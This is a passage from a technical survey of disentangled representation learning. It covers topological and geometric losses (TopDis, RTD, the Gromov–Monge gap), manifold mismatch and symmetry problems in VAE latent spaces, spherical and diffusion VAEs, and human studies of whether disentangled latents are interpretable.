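Balabin and colleagues illustrate the argument with four rows of sprites. The second row is the first with every sprite moved right by the same amount. The third keeps the positions of the second but transforms each sprite at random, and the fourth rescales the sprites of the third. They report zero RTD between the first two rows and between the last two, but a large RTD between the second and third. RTD can therefore distinguish a uniform change from one that differs at random between images. But the example does not compare a true factor with a mixture. Moving every sprite diagonally by the same amount would also give an RTD of zero, because the pixel distance between two images stays the same when both sprites move together.

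Balabin and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition U.1, that links their loss to the score of Zhou and colleagues, which compares slices by their relative living times (RLT). Suppose that the topological loss is below $\varepsilon$ for every shift of at most 1/8 along a factor. For any two values $k$ and $k'$ of that factor, the Wasserstein distance between the slices' relative living times then satisfies

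$$W\big(\mathrm{RLT}(k),\mathrm{RLT}(k')\big) < \frac{16\,\varepsilon}{\alpha_{\max}},$$

where $\alpha_{\max}$ is the end of the range of scales. The proof moves one slice to the other in steps. Percentiles run from 0 to 1, so eight shifts of at most 1/8 are always enough. Each shift changes the relative living times by less than $2\varepsilon/\alpha_{\max}$, with one $\varepsilon$ for each of two dimensions of the barcode. The bound only guarantees a difference of less than one hole if the loss is below a sixteenth of $\alpha_{\max}$.

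The proposition is stated for a true factor, but its proof never uses that assumption, so a latent that mixes factors and has a low loss will also have similar slices. On the cylinder discussed earlier, the latent "angle plus height" mixed two factors, yet its slices all had the same shape. The proposition also concerns the loss for images from a single slice, whereas TopDis computes its loss on batches in which every factor varies.

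### Mixed directions are continuous too

The argument shows that a true factor preserves topology, but the training method relies on the converse, that a latent which preserves topology is a true factor. Suppose the decoder is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Shifting a latent then means encoding an image, moving its code, and decoding the result. All three steps are continuous and reversible, so the shift is a homeomorphism. This holds whether the latent controls the size of a disk or a mixture of its size and brightness, so both latents would have zero loss under a purely topological measure.

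After a shift, about 56 images remain in a training batch, and any two sets of 56 separate points are homeomorphic. RTD can distinguish them only because it records the distances at which the points connect.

A latent that the decoder ignores also has a topological loss of exactly zero, since shifting it does not change the images. Training could therefore reduce this loss by making latents inactive, which would also reduce the KL term. Only the reconstruction error penalises this. Unlike the StyleGAN search, TopDis training does not filter out directions with no visible effect.

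### How distances can favour the true axes

A small calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates how RTD could still favour the true factors. It assumes that two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the distance between two images equals the distance between their factor values. The latents are standard normal, and in the correct code each latent's percentile is the value of one factor.

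Take the codes (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their factor values are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.841, 0.5), so the images are 0.341 apart. In a code rotated by 45°, the same images have the codes (0, 0) and (0.707, 0.707). An upward shift of the first rotated latent by 1/8 takes 0 to 0.319 and 0.707 to 1.202. Rotating the codes back and converting them to percentiles gives the new factor values:

| Shift of 1/8 | Factors of first image | Factors of second image | Distance |
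|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.841, 0.500) | 0.341 |
| true axis, up | (0.625, 0.500) | (0.966, 0.500) | 0.341 |
| 45° axis, up | (0.589, 0.589) | (0.911, 0.637) | 0.326 |
| 45° axis, down | (0.411, 0.411) | (0.772, 0.399) | 0.361 |

Along a true axis, the shift adds 0.125 to one factor of every image, so all distances stay the same and RTD is zero. Along the 45° axis, the factors change by different amounts in the two images. For this pair alone, the upward shift gives an RTD of about 0.008, a small difference that favours the correct code.

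The result depends on shifting percentiles. If the shift instead added a constant 0.319 to every latent value, a move along the true axis would reduce the distance from 0.341 to 0.281. This may help explain why the constant shift did worse in the ablation on MPI3D.

The preference for the true factors also depends on their distribution. Suppose that the factors are normal and image distance equals the distance between codes. A shift along a true axis now moves 0 to 0.32 and 1 to 1.83, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 1.51, and even a correct latent has a positive loss. Rotating all the codes changes neither their distances nor their joint distribution, so the loss, averaged over random batches, is the same for the true axes as for any rotated ones.

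In the standard test datasets, all the values of a factor are equally frequent, so each factor is close to uniformly distributed. Many natural properties, such as height, are closer to a normal distribution, so the tests may favour TopDis more than real data would.

### Recovering factors from local isometry

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved that distances can identify the factors under similar conditions. They assume that the map $g$ from factors to images is a local isometry, so a small change in the factors produces an equally large change in the image. In terms of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $g$, the condition is

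$$J(z)^{\mathsf T}J(z) = I.$$

The diagonal entries of this equation mean that each factor changes the image at the same rate, and the off-diagonal entries mean that different factors change it in perpendicular directions. Horan and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian, and that their possible values form one connected region.

The method has two stages. Hessian eigenmaps (HLLE) finds each image's nearest neighbours, fits a flat patch to each neighbourhood with principal component analysis, and combines the patches into one set of coordinates. With unlimited data, these coordinates equal the factors up to a linear transformation, so each coordinate may still mix several factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) then undoes the mixing by looking for the directions in which the data are least like a normal distribution.

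Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, shows why this works. It is zero for a normal variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For an equally weighted sum of two independent uniform variables it is −0.6, so ICA can find the original axes because they are less normal than the sum. If the factors are normal, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction and the method fails, as in the calculation above.

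Local isometry rules out the rotated code, which gives the same two images percentiles of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.760, 0.760). These are 0.368 apart, but the images are only 0.341 apart. Horan and colleagues also allow the factors to be rescaled, so if horizontal position satisfies the condition, the method still separates the factors when someone records the logarithm of that position instead.

Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic images generated by StyleGAN2. Each set had 3,000 images and two factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. On one set of cats, the average correlation between the factors and the recovered coordinates was 0.970, compared with 0.390 for an autoencoder baseline. The eigenmaps took about six seconds per set and ICA less than one, while training the autoencoder took over an hour. They then trained another autoencoder to reproduce the recovered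 coordinates, so that it could also encode new images.

They acknowledge that 3,000 images is a very dense sample for two factors. With five factors, the same density along each axis would require about 490 million images. The choice of generator may also have helped. *Disentangled Representation Learning with the Gromov-Monge Gap* (Uscidda, Eyring and colleagues, 2024) lists StyleGAN2 among the models that encourage latents to preserve scaled distances, so StyleGAN2 images may satisfy local isometry better than ordinary photographs.

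### The Gromov–Monge gap

A VAE cannot generally preserve all distances, because its latents must also follow the prior. If a uniform factor becomes a normal latent, the latent's step from 0 to 1 covers 0.341 of the factor's range, but its step from 1 to 2 covers only 0.136. A penalty on every change of distance would therefore push the latents away from the normal distribution. Uscidda and colleagues avoid this by penalising only avoidable distortion.

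Let $T$ be the encoder or decoder, and let $c$ and $c'$ be measures of distance or angle before and after the map. The distortion is

$$\mathrm{DST}(T) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(c(x,x') - c'(T(x),T(x'))\big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over pairs of points. The Gromov–Monge gap subtracts the smallest distortion possible when matching the same two distributions, written GW for Gromov–Wasserstein:

$$\mathrm{GMG}(T) = \mathrm{DST}(T) - \mathrm{GW}.$$

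For example, suppose a map has to send points at 0, 1 and 3 to positions 0, 1 and 2. Keeping them in order changes the three pairwise distances from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 1 and 2, so the squared changes add up to 2. No other arrangement does better, so the gap is zero. Swapping the last two points raises the sum to 6, which gives a gap of 4, leaving out the constant factor.

The full loss adds the gap to the β-VAE loss:

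$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_\beta + \lambda_e\,\mathrm{GMG}(\text{encoder}) + \lambda_d\,\mathrm{GMG}(\text{decoder}).$$

Uscidda and colleagues compared plain distances, distances with a learned scale, and angles measured from the origin. On 3D Shapes, preserving angles in the decoder worked best. With that choice, the average DCI disentanglement scores over five seeds included the following:

| Dataset | Base model | No geometric penalty | Plain distortion | Gromov–Monge gap |
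|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 0.658 ± 0.156 | 0.768 ± 0.041 | 0.821 ± 0.045 |
| 3D Shapes | β-TCVAE with HFS | 0.902 ± 0.075 | 0.919 ± 0.094 | 0.969 ± 0.049 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.262 ± 0.185 | 0.286 ± 0.193 | 0.395 ± 0.152 |
| dSprites | β-TCVAE with HFS | 0.487 ± 0.102 | 0.490 ± 0.112 | 0.501 ± 0.085 |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | β-VAE | 0.268 ± 0.002 | 0.282 ± 0.003 | 0.283 ± 0.006 |
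| Cars3D (rendered cars) | β-TCVAE | 0.323 ± 0.046 | 0.337 ± 0.042 | 0.364 ± 0.057 |

The gap raised the average in all 12 distinct comparisons with the base models, but only three of the gains exceeded the larger of the two spreads. The models with a geometric penalty also had an extra weight to tune, which gave them more chances to do well.

It is unclear why the gap should separate factors, because rotating every code about the origin leaves all distances and angles between codes unchanged. The gap is therefore the same for a correct code and a rotated one. Horan and colleagues needed ICA to find the correct rotation, but ICA cannot find it for a VAE whose codes are normally distributed. Something else has to select the axes, perhaps the independent noise the encoder adds to each latent. Uscidda and colleagues attribute practical success partly to the inductive biases of autoencoders.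 TopDis has an advantage here because it shifts one latent at a time, so its loss can change when the code rotates.

### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

The true factors and the mixed ones in Locatello and colleagues' theorem produce identical data, so the topology and the distances between images are the same for both. Balabin and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that, because TopDis uses topological properties of the data, Locatello and colleagues' statistical arguments "do not apply" to it.

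The theorem also covers uniform factors, so preserving topology favours the true factors in the two-image example only if we further assume that image distance equals factor distance. The theorem allows such assumptions, and Horan and colleagues state that their result does not contradict it.

Balabin and colleagues also appeal to Higgins and colleagues' suggestion that a system could discover the natural factors by acting on the world, and they describe their shifts as a form of active intervention. But unlike pushing a real object, shifting a latent doesn't produce a new observation, only another image from the same decoder. If the decoder mixes size and brightness, the shift will change both, and the resulting image won't show that they are separate properties.

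In an appendix, Balabin and colleagues give a better account, in which the loss is an inductive bias towards factors that cause continuous changes and only mildly affect the topology of the cloud of images. A factor may still change the topology of the objects in the images, for example by turning a disk into a ring. For categorical factors such as object shape, the decoder has to fill in intermediate images that the dataset lacks, so they expect a slightly higher loss. In their measurements on 3D Shapes, however, object shape had the lowest loss of the six factors.

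More recent work replaces distance preservation with other assumptions about how factors produce images. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims that the factors are identifiable if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the generator's Jacobian is orthogonal. Small changes in different factors then move the image in perpendicular directions. This condition is weaker than local isometry because the rates of change can differ. The paper presents its result as a challenge to the impossibility theorem, but the result also depends on an added assumption. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats the orthogonal Jacobian as one of several conditions on the generator and reports results that hold for a broad range of factor distributions.

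### When pixel distance is a poor guide

All of this depends on whether distances between images reflect differences in the factors, and pixel distance often reflects them poorly. If a white 10 × 10 square on a black background moves right by one pixel, the distance between the new image and the original is 4.5. After four pixels, the distance has only doubled to 8.9, and it stops growing once the square no longer overlaps its original position. Most small shifts beyond that point leave the distance unchanged, whether they change one position coordinate or both, so comparing such images during training provides little information about the axes.

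For other factors, even the correct latent can change distances. Two non-overlapping squares with sides of 10 and 14 pixels are 17.2 apart. Lengthening each square's sides by 2 pixels raises the distance to 20. TopDis therefore penalises a latent that correctly changes only size. However, the four-row illustration has an RTD of zero for rescaled sprites, so Balabin and colleagues may have normalised the distances first.

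Photographs are harder still, because pixel differences can be a poor measure of how much a factor has changed. If a shirt has vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel of the pattern, while moving it by two changes almost none. A small change in the colour of a large background can also alter the pixels more in total than a change in someone's expression.

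Using a network's features instead of pixels could reduce the influence of backgrounds and fine texture, but the choice of network becomes part of the inductive bias. For example, if the features hardly change when an object rotates, a latent that mixes size with rotation will have nearly the same loss as one that controls size alone.

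## Must the latent space have the same shape as the data?

Even if distances between images reflected the factors perfectly, some factors would not fit on a single latent. Rotation is the simplest example, because angles form a circle and a latent is a line. Suppose a continuous encoder gives an object at angle θ the value $f(\theta)$, and compare each view with the opposite one:

$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180^\circ).$$

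If an encoder maps each viewing angle to a single number without jumps, the difference between the codes of two opposite views changes sign after half a turn, so it must be zero at some angle along the way. At that angle, the two opposite views share a code. An encoder that gives every angle its own value therefore has to jump somewhere, for example between 359° and 1°.

Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so their output can't jump, but it can change steeply. Suppose a latent that encodes an object's rotation rises from 1 to 359 as the object turns from 1° to 359°, then falls back to 1 over the remaining 2°. An object at exactly 0° gets a value of about 180, and the decoder draws it facing the wrong way. A dataset with only ten angles, 36° apart, may have no images in that 2° range, which would hide the fault.

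*Diffusion Variational Autoencoders* (Pérez Rey, Menkovski and Portegies, 2019) describes the same tear for pictures of an object on a turntable. With one latent, some views from almost the same angle end up far apart. The usual term for this problem, manifold mismatch, comes from *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018).

The latent space must be able to contain the data's shape, but it need not have the same shape. A circle fits in a plane, as in the code (cos θ, sin θ) from the discussion of symmetries, so a VAE with ten latents can contain the circle of a rotating object's angles. The tear appears only if a single latent has to encode the angle. With two latents, the codes still don't match the normal prior. If they form a ring around the centre, the decoder gets no training within 0.5 of the centre, where about 12% of draws from the prior fall.

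### Symmetric objects

Giving rotation its own pair of latents is not always enough either. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, studied codes with two separate parts, one containing only the state of a transformation, such as position or angle, and the other containing everything else about the image.

Their simplest example is an image of three pixels that can shift sideways, with wrap-around. Most images have three distinct shifted versions, so the position part of the code needs three values, and every image should use the same three. But an all-black image looks the same after any shift, and an encoder cannot give one image three codes.

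Bouchacourt and colleagues extend this to a theorem that no continuous encoder can both allow perfect reconstruction and separate the action of a finite group on the space of all images into its own part of the code. With ten rotations, for example, the angle part can take only ten separate values. Any image can fade gradually into any other, but a continuous encoder cannot jump from one value to another along the way.

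The theorem covers every possible combination of pixel values, including blank images and static. A dataset that shows one asymmetric object at different angles avoids the problem, and the circular code works for it. The problem returns when a dataset contains symmetric or nearly symmetric objects.

For example, an equilateral triangle looks the same after a 120° turn. If one corner is very slightly longer than the others, the turned triangle gives a different but nearly identical image. A circular code of radius 1 should place the two images 120° apart, a distance of 1.73, however small the difference between the corners. An encoder that does this is discontinuous at the perfect triangle. The same conflict affects dSprites, where squares rotated about 90° apart and ellipses rotated about 180° apart are nearly identical images with very different orientation labels.

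Bouchacourt and colleagues also argue that the other part of the code, which describes the shape, cannot be differentiable at symmetric images, but this is not true in general. Suppose an image is a single number $x$ and the only transformation changes its sign. Then $x^2$ is differentiable everywhere, ignores the sign and still distinguishes numbers with different absolute values. It changes very slowly near zero, the symmetric case, so the shape part may be insensitive there, but it can still be differentiable.

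The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each digit shown at ten angles. When the data contained only fours, a VAE, a β-VAE and CCI-VAE each had one latent that roughly controlled rotation. When the data contained all ten digits, none of the models had such a latent. Rotating a digit changed many latents, and principal component analysis showed that these changes were not confined to a few directions in the latent space.

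Supervision helped only partly. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pairs of images with a known angle between them, requiring it to produce the rotated image by rotating the first two latents and leaving the rest unchanged. This worked for only some digits. On 2,000 random shapes, each made by joining five points with straight lines, the model often drew a stereotyped shape instead of the right one. The researchers could not rule out that a larger model with more training would succeed, so the claim of impossibility depends on the theorem rather than on these experiments, which show a practical difficulty.

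### Operators that act on the whole code

Their alternative does not require each factor to have its own latents. Instead, each transformation has an operator, a rule for changing the code, which may change every latent at once. The code must still be equivariant, meaning that when a transformation is applied to the input, the code changes as the operator specifies.

For the three-pixel image, the code can simply be the pixel values $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$. The operator for a shift to the right moves each number along one place:

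$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_1\\p_2\\p_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}p_3\\p_1\\p_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Shifting leaves the black image's code, (0, 0, 0), unchanged, so symmetric images cause no conflict. For ten rotations and a code of 800 numbers, the shift operator divides the code into 80 groups of ten and shifts the numbers within each group.

Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that a linear encoder is enough for the shift operator if the transformation runs in a cycle and moves every pixel. The proof compares the traces of matrices. A trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it stays the same under any change of coordinates. A transformation that moves every pixel has a trace of 0, and so does the shift operator. Rotating two latents by 36° and leaving the other 798 unchanged has a trace of about 799.6, so no invertible linear encoder can convert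 the image rotation into it.

The table below shows the squared errors on test images. For the last column, the model had to infer the size of each transformation from a pair of images.

| Data | Two latents only | Shift operator, known transformation | Shift operator, inferred transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Shapes, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
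| Digits, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |

The shift operator also scored better on linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD), with 0.0020 compared with 0.0106 for the two-latent operator (lower is better). But both operators appear to have used a linear encoder in this comparison, and the trace argument already shows that the two-latent operator cannot succeed with one.

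A stack of shift operators can handle transformations whose order matters. With four rotations and five translations in each direction, the error on shapes was 0.0049. Under the symmetry definition of Higgins and colleagues, these rotations and translations would belong in one part of the code because they do not commute.

This flexibility makes the definition very easy to satisfy. Raw pixels meet it for any reversible transformation of the image, since the transformation itself can serve as the operator. A user may therefore be able to rotate an object through a distributed code but not read its angle from any particular latent. The method also needs pairs of transformed images and a finite cycle of steps. Bouchacourt and colleagues leave open how to extend it to local deformations, scenes with several moving objects, and rotations that hide part of an object.

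### Latent spaces with a chosen shape

Another approach keeps a readable latent space but gives it the shape of the factors. In a spherical VAE, every code is a point on a sphere. The encoder computes a mean direction $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, and draws the code from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the usual counterpart of a normal distribution on a sphere:

$$q(z\mid x) \propto \exp(\kappa\,\mu^{\mathsf T} z).$$

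With κ = 0, every direction is equally likely. With κ = 2, the density at the mean direction is about 55 times the density at the opposite point. *Modeling Barrett's Esophagus Progression using Geometric Variational Autoencoders* (2023), a medical application, explains that the main attraction of a spherical latent space is its finite area, which allows a uniform prior. No uniform distribution exists over an infinite flat space.

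*Increasing Expressivity of a Hyperspherical VAE* (2019) reports that the original spherical VAE also did well on data without any clear spherical structure, so better results with a sphere do not show that the data are spherical. The VAE likely did well on such data because a sphere has limited area and its prior does not pull codes towards a centre.

The von Mises–Fisher distribution is also limited in practice because a single number sets its spread in every direction, as *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) describes. An ordinary VAE has a separate noise level for each latent, which may help it find the right axes, and a spherical VAE lacks this bias. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026), which applies similar ideas to the features of image-recognition networks, adds that the distribution can be unstable and slow to sample, problems that the power spherical distribution, a 2020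 replacement, helped to solve.

The diffusion VAE of Pérez Rey and colleagues works with any closed manifold, such as a sphere, a torus (a doughnut's surface) or the space of three-dimensional rotations. The encoder outputs a point and a time $t$. The model then takes a short random walk from that point to produce the latent code, returning to the nearest point of the manifold after each step. For example, a step from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.3) leaves the unit circle. Dividing the new vector by its length puts it back on the circle at (0.949, 0.316), about 18° from the start.

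This procedure avoids a problem with moving the same pattern of noise around a sphere. A random step at the south pole has a direction, and no continuous rule can carry that direction to every other point on the sphere. Pérez Rey and colleagues believe this makes the spherical VAE's sampling rule discontinuous.

The prior is uniform, and the KL term has no exact formula in general. For short times on a circle it is approximately

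$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{e\,t}.$$

Specifying an angle to within about 6° ($t = 0.01$) therefore adds about 2.7 to the loss. *Small time asymptotics of the entropy of the heat kernel* (2022) later developed the approximation needed for general closed manifolds.

### Does the right shape help?

Pérez Rey and colleagues tested the diffusion VAE on shifted copies of one periodic picture, the smooth pattern cos θ + cos φ on 64 × 64 pixels. Anything shifted past one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, so the two factors, horizontal and vertical shift, form a torus. A flat torus latent space reproduced the shifts almost without distortion, but codes on a sphere left large areas of it empty.

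The published total loss for the flat torus does not match its own reconstruction error and KL term, so the last column here adds the two terms again, leaving out a constant:

| Latent space | Mean squared error | KL term | Sum on the scale of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | 0.0090 | 6.42 | 24.9 |
| Sphere | 0.0282 | 3.45 | 61.2 |
| Plane | 0.0085 | 8.26 | 25.7 |
| Three-dimensional space | 0.0046 | 9.73 | 19.2 |

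The toroidal latent space does clearly better than the spherical one, but the plane does about as well as the torus, even though a torus cannot fit in a plane without being cut or folded. Three-dimensional space does better still, perhaps because a torus fits there. Pérez Rey and colleagues caution that the KL terms of flat and closed spaces are not directly comparable. Even so, a user who did not know the shape of the factors could not have found it by choosing the latent space with the lowest loss.

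Matching the shape does not separate the factors either. If $x$ and $y$ are the two shifts, the code $(x+y,\ y)$, with wrap-around, also covers the torus exactly once and is continuous in both directions, but its first coordinate mixes the shifts. In this experiment, the distances between images favoured the unmixed code because the smooth pattern gives the data almost the same geometry as the flat torus.

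The method failed when the picture contained too much fine detail. A small shift in such a picture changes many pixels, as with the striped shirt in the discussion of pixel distance. The networks also had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours. Pérez Rey and colleagues expected convolutional networks, which have this information, to perform better. In their first attempts, training on simple pictures beforehand raised the success rate.

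### Topological degree

Ravelonanosy and colleagues tested whether an encoder covers a latent space of the right shape. They used the topological degree, which is the number of times the encoder wraps the data around the latent space, with a sign for direction. On a circle, the map from θ to 2θ has degree 2, a reflection has degree −1, and a map that sends every angle to the same point has degree 0.

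One way to calculate the degree is to choose a typical target point and add up the inputs that map to it, counting each as +1 if the map preserves orientation there and −1 if it reverses it. A homeomorphism maps exactly one input to each point, so its degree is +1 or −1.

A map of degree ±1 is not necessarily a homeomorphism. For example, a map that goes once around the circle but turns back a little on the way reaches some points three times. These passes count as +1, −1 and +1, so the degree is still 1. For maps between spheres, a degree of ±1 guarantees only that the map can be continuously deformed into a homeomorphism. However, an encoder of degree 0 or 2 cannot be a homeomorphism.

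The data came from spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. Ravelonanosy and colleagues took a pattern of bands around an axis and rotated it in 4,266 random ways. Because the bands look the same from every side of the axis, the only factor is the axis's direction, which is a point on a sphere. They used only odd values of $L$, which sets how fine the bands are. With an even $L$, reversing the axis would give the same pattern, and the factors would no longer form a sphere. Each example is a list of $2L+1$ numbers, from 11 for $L = 5$ to 23 for $L = 11$.

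Each model was trained five times for each value of $L$. Half the data had labels, which were used in an extra loss for linear symmetry-based disentanglement.

| $L$ | Diffusion VAE, runs ending at ±1 | Spherical VAE, runs ending at ±1 | Diffusion VAE, LSBD score | Spherical VAE, LSBD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.008 | 0.29 |
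| 11 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The diffusion VAE was clearly more reliable on the finer patterns. But the correct degree did not guarantee a good LSBD score. At $L = 7$ every run of both models ended with degree ±1, yet the scores were much worse than at $L = 5$.

Ravelonanosy and colleagues also tested whether a poor initialization could trap a model. A continuous deformation of a map between spheres cannot change its degree, so an encoder that started with degree 0 might never reach ±1. In 15 further runs of the diffusion VAE, 14 started with a degree of 0 or 2, and all of them finished at ±1. This may be because the network first computes a point in ordinary space and then projects it onto the sphere. If training moves that point through the centre, its direction flips and the degree can change.

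These results provide little evidence about learning without labels. Ravelonanosy and colleagues acknowledge that they used a relatively large share of labelled data. They report that patterns with a small $L$ need much less, although they did not study this systematically.

The calculation also becomes impractical when there are many factors. It divides the sphere into small triangles, and for a $d$-dimensional shape, the number of pieces of width δ grows as $\delta^{-d}$. With δ = 0.1, that is roughly 100 pieces in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. The algorithm must also produce an input for any chosen point on the data's shape, which is possible for rotated patterns but not for a collection of photographs.

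### Losses that preserve the data's shape

A topological autoencoder does not require the data's shape to be specified in advance, because its loss compares each batch of data with the latent codes for that batch. *Persistence-based topological optimization* gives the general form as an ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for differences in persistent homology, and uses the method from *Topological Autoencoders* (Moor, Horn and colleagues, 2020) as its reference.

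Their loss does not compare every distance. It selects the edges of the minimum spanning tree, which are the distances at which separate pieces join. Let $A^X$ and $A^Z$ be the tables of distances between the inputs and between the codes, and let $\pi^X$ and $\pi^Z$ be the edges of the two trees. The topological loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \tfrac12\big\lVert A^X[\pi^X]-A^Z[\pi^X]\big\rVert^2+\tfrac12\big\lVert A^Z[\pi^Z]-A^X[\pi^Z]\big\rVert^2.$$

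Both halves of the loss are necessary. Suppose three data points lie at 0, 1 and 2, and the encoder folds the line so that their codes are 0, 1 and 0. The data's tree links neighbouring points, whose codes are still 1 apart, so the first half of the loss is zero. But the codes' tree links the two outer points, which are 0 apart in the code and 2 apart in the data. The second half is therefore ½ × 2² = 2, so the loss penalises the fold.

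Moor and colleagues warn that a loss of zero does not in general guarantee identical barcodes. The bars for loops can still differ, but those for connected pieces, the only features in their main experiments, must match. If both halves of the loss are zero, each space's minimum spanning tree has the same total length in both spaces, so neither tree can be longer than the other and their bars must have the same lengths.

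*Topological Autoencoders* tested its method on ten 100-dimensional spheres inside a larger one, reducing each point to two latent variables. Only its autoencoder showed the small spheres inside the large one. t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data, cut the outer sphere open and scattered its points around the others. No method can fit a 100-dimensional sphere into a plane without tearing or collapsing it, so the autoencoder preserved the arrangement of the groups of points, not the topology of each sphere.

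The topological loss also brought the density of the codes closer to that of the data, with a mismatch of 0.326 compared with 0.746 for a plain autoencoder. On images, it raised the reconstruction error from 0.102 to 0.121 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but hardly changed it for MNIST or for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Trofimov and colleagues' RTD autoencoder replaces this loss with RTD between the inputs and the codes. RTD can also detect loops and, as described earlier, gives a stronger guarantee when it is zero in every dimension.

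Later work has mainly made these losses faster to compute or more robust. In the *RTD-Lite* experiments, an autoencoder with the RTD-Lite loss trained much faster than the RTD autoencoder and did not need a first stage without the topological loss, though it did slightly worse on the nested spheres. Wang and Hu did not expect their symmetric version to do dramatically better than the others, because all these losses rely on similar principles.

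A loss that preserves the shape of noisy data also preserves some of the noise. *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization* (2025) addresses this by first moving each point towards an estimate of the underlying manifold, then training an autoencoder with topological and geometric penalties on the corrected points.

### Rotating the code

None of these losses gives an individual latent a meaning. Both the loss of Moor and colleagues and RTD depend on the codes only through the distances between them. If $R$ is a rotation of the latent space, then

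$$\lVert Rz_i-Rz_j\rVert=\lVert R(z_i-z_j)\rVert=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert,$$

so neither loss changes.

In the earlier disk example, the rotated code that mixes size with brightness therefore has the same topological loss as the code that separates them. The decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer, so the reconstruction error need not change either, and the training objective of an ordinary autoencoder does not favor the separated code.

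Moor and colleagues present their codes as easier to interpret, but their evidence is two-dimensional plots and measures of distance and density. These can show which groups of images lie near one another, but not whether a latent varies with a factor. Like the Gromov–Monge gap, their objective needs something else to select the axes, and this must change when the code rotates, as the shift along one latent does in TopDis.

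## Do disentangled factors make a model easier to understand and control?

Researchers hope that disentangled codes will be easier to understand and control because each latent follows one factor. A person should then be able to name the factor by watching how images change as the latent varies, and predict how changing the latent will alter an image they have not seen before. They should also be able to edit that factor without disturbing the others.

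Disentanglement scores test only whether each latent follows one factor, which is the starting condition for understanding and control. Testing whether people can name a latent and predict its effect requires human participants. A computer can test editing by changing one latent and measuring what else changes, but only for properties it can measure.

### Matching an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, knew of no earlier work that compared disentanglement scores with human understanding. In their task, a participant sees a starting image, a target image and one slider for each latent. Moving a slider immediately changes the starting image, and the participant has to bring it to 90% agreement with the target. Participants may skip a question after trying for 30 seconds. Someone who knows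 what the latents mean should know which slider to move and how far, so the task tests naming and predicting together.

The first online experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3\sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The five factors of Sinelines are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 participants worked with a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders control the true factors. They answered five questions per model and rated its difficulty from 1 to 7 (hardest).

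| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

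People solved more questions with the more disentangled models, and the gap between the autoencoder and the true factors is far too large to be due to chance. But even with sliders for the true factors, participants failed a quarter of the dSprites questions. The dSprites and Sinelines VAEs had the same DCI score, yet participants found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE almost as easy as the true factors. Interviews suggest the difference came from what the sliders controlled. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height, while two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the sprite diagonally, which one participant found confusing.

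Another 60 people tried a task closer to reading a printed latent traversal. They looked at fixed pictures of what a latent does, then guessed whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. The results hardly distinguished the models. In one version, participants were correct 81% of the time for the Sinelines autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, apparently because they matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent meant. Circular factors caused some of the trouble, because the lowest and highest values of an angle produce nearly the same picture. Accuracy for rotation and phase fell close to the 33% expected by chance.

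The second online experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have no list of true factors. Each of 105 participants worked with one model. When the models had five continuous latents, participants solved 38% of the questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with β-TCVAE. They did best, solving 73%, with a β-TCVAE that Ross and colleagues had trained with digit labels so that users could choose the digit directly.

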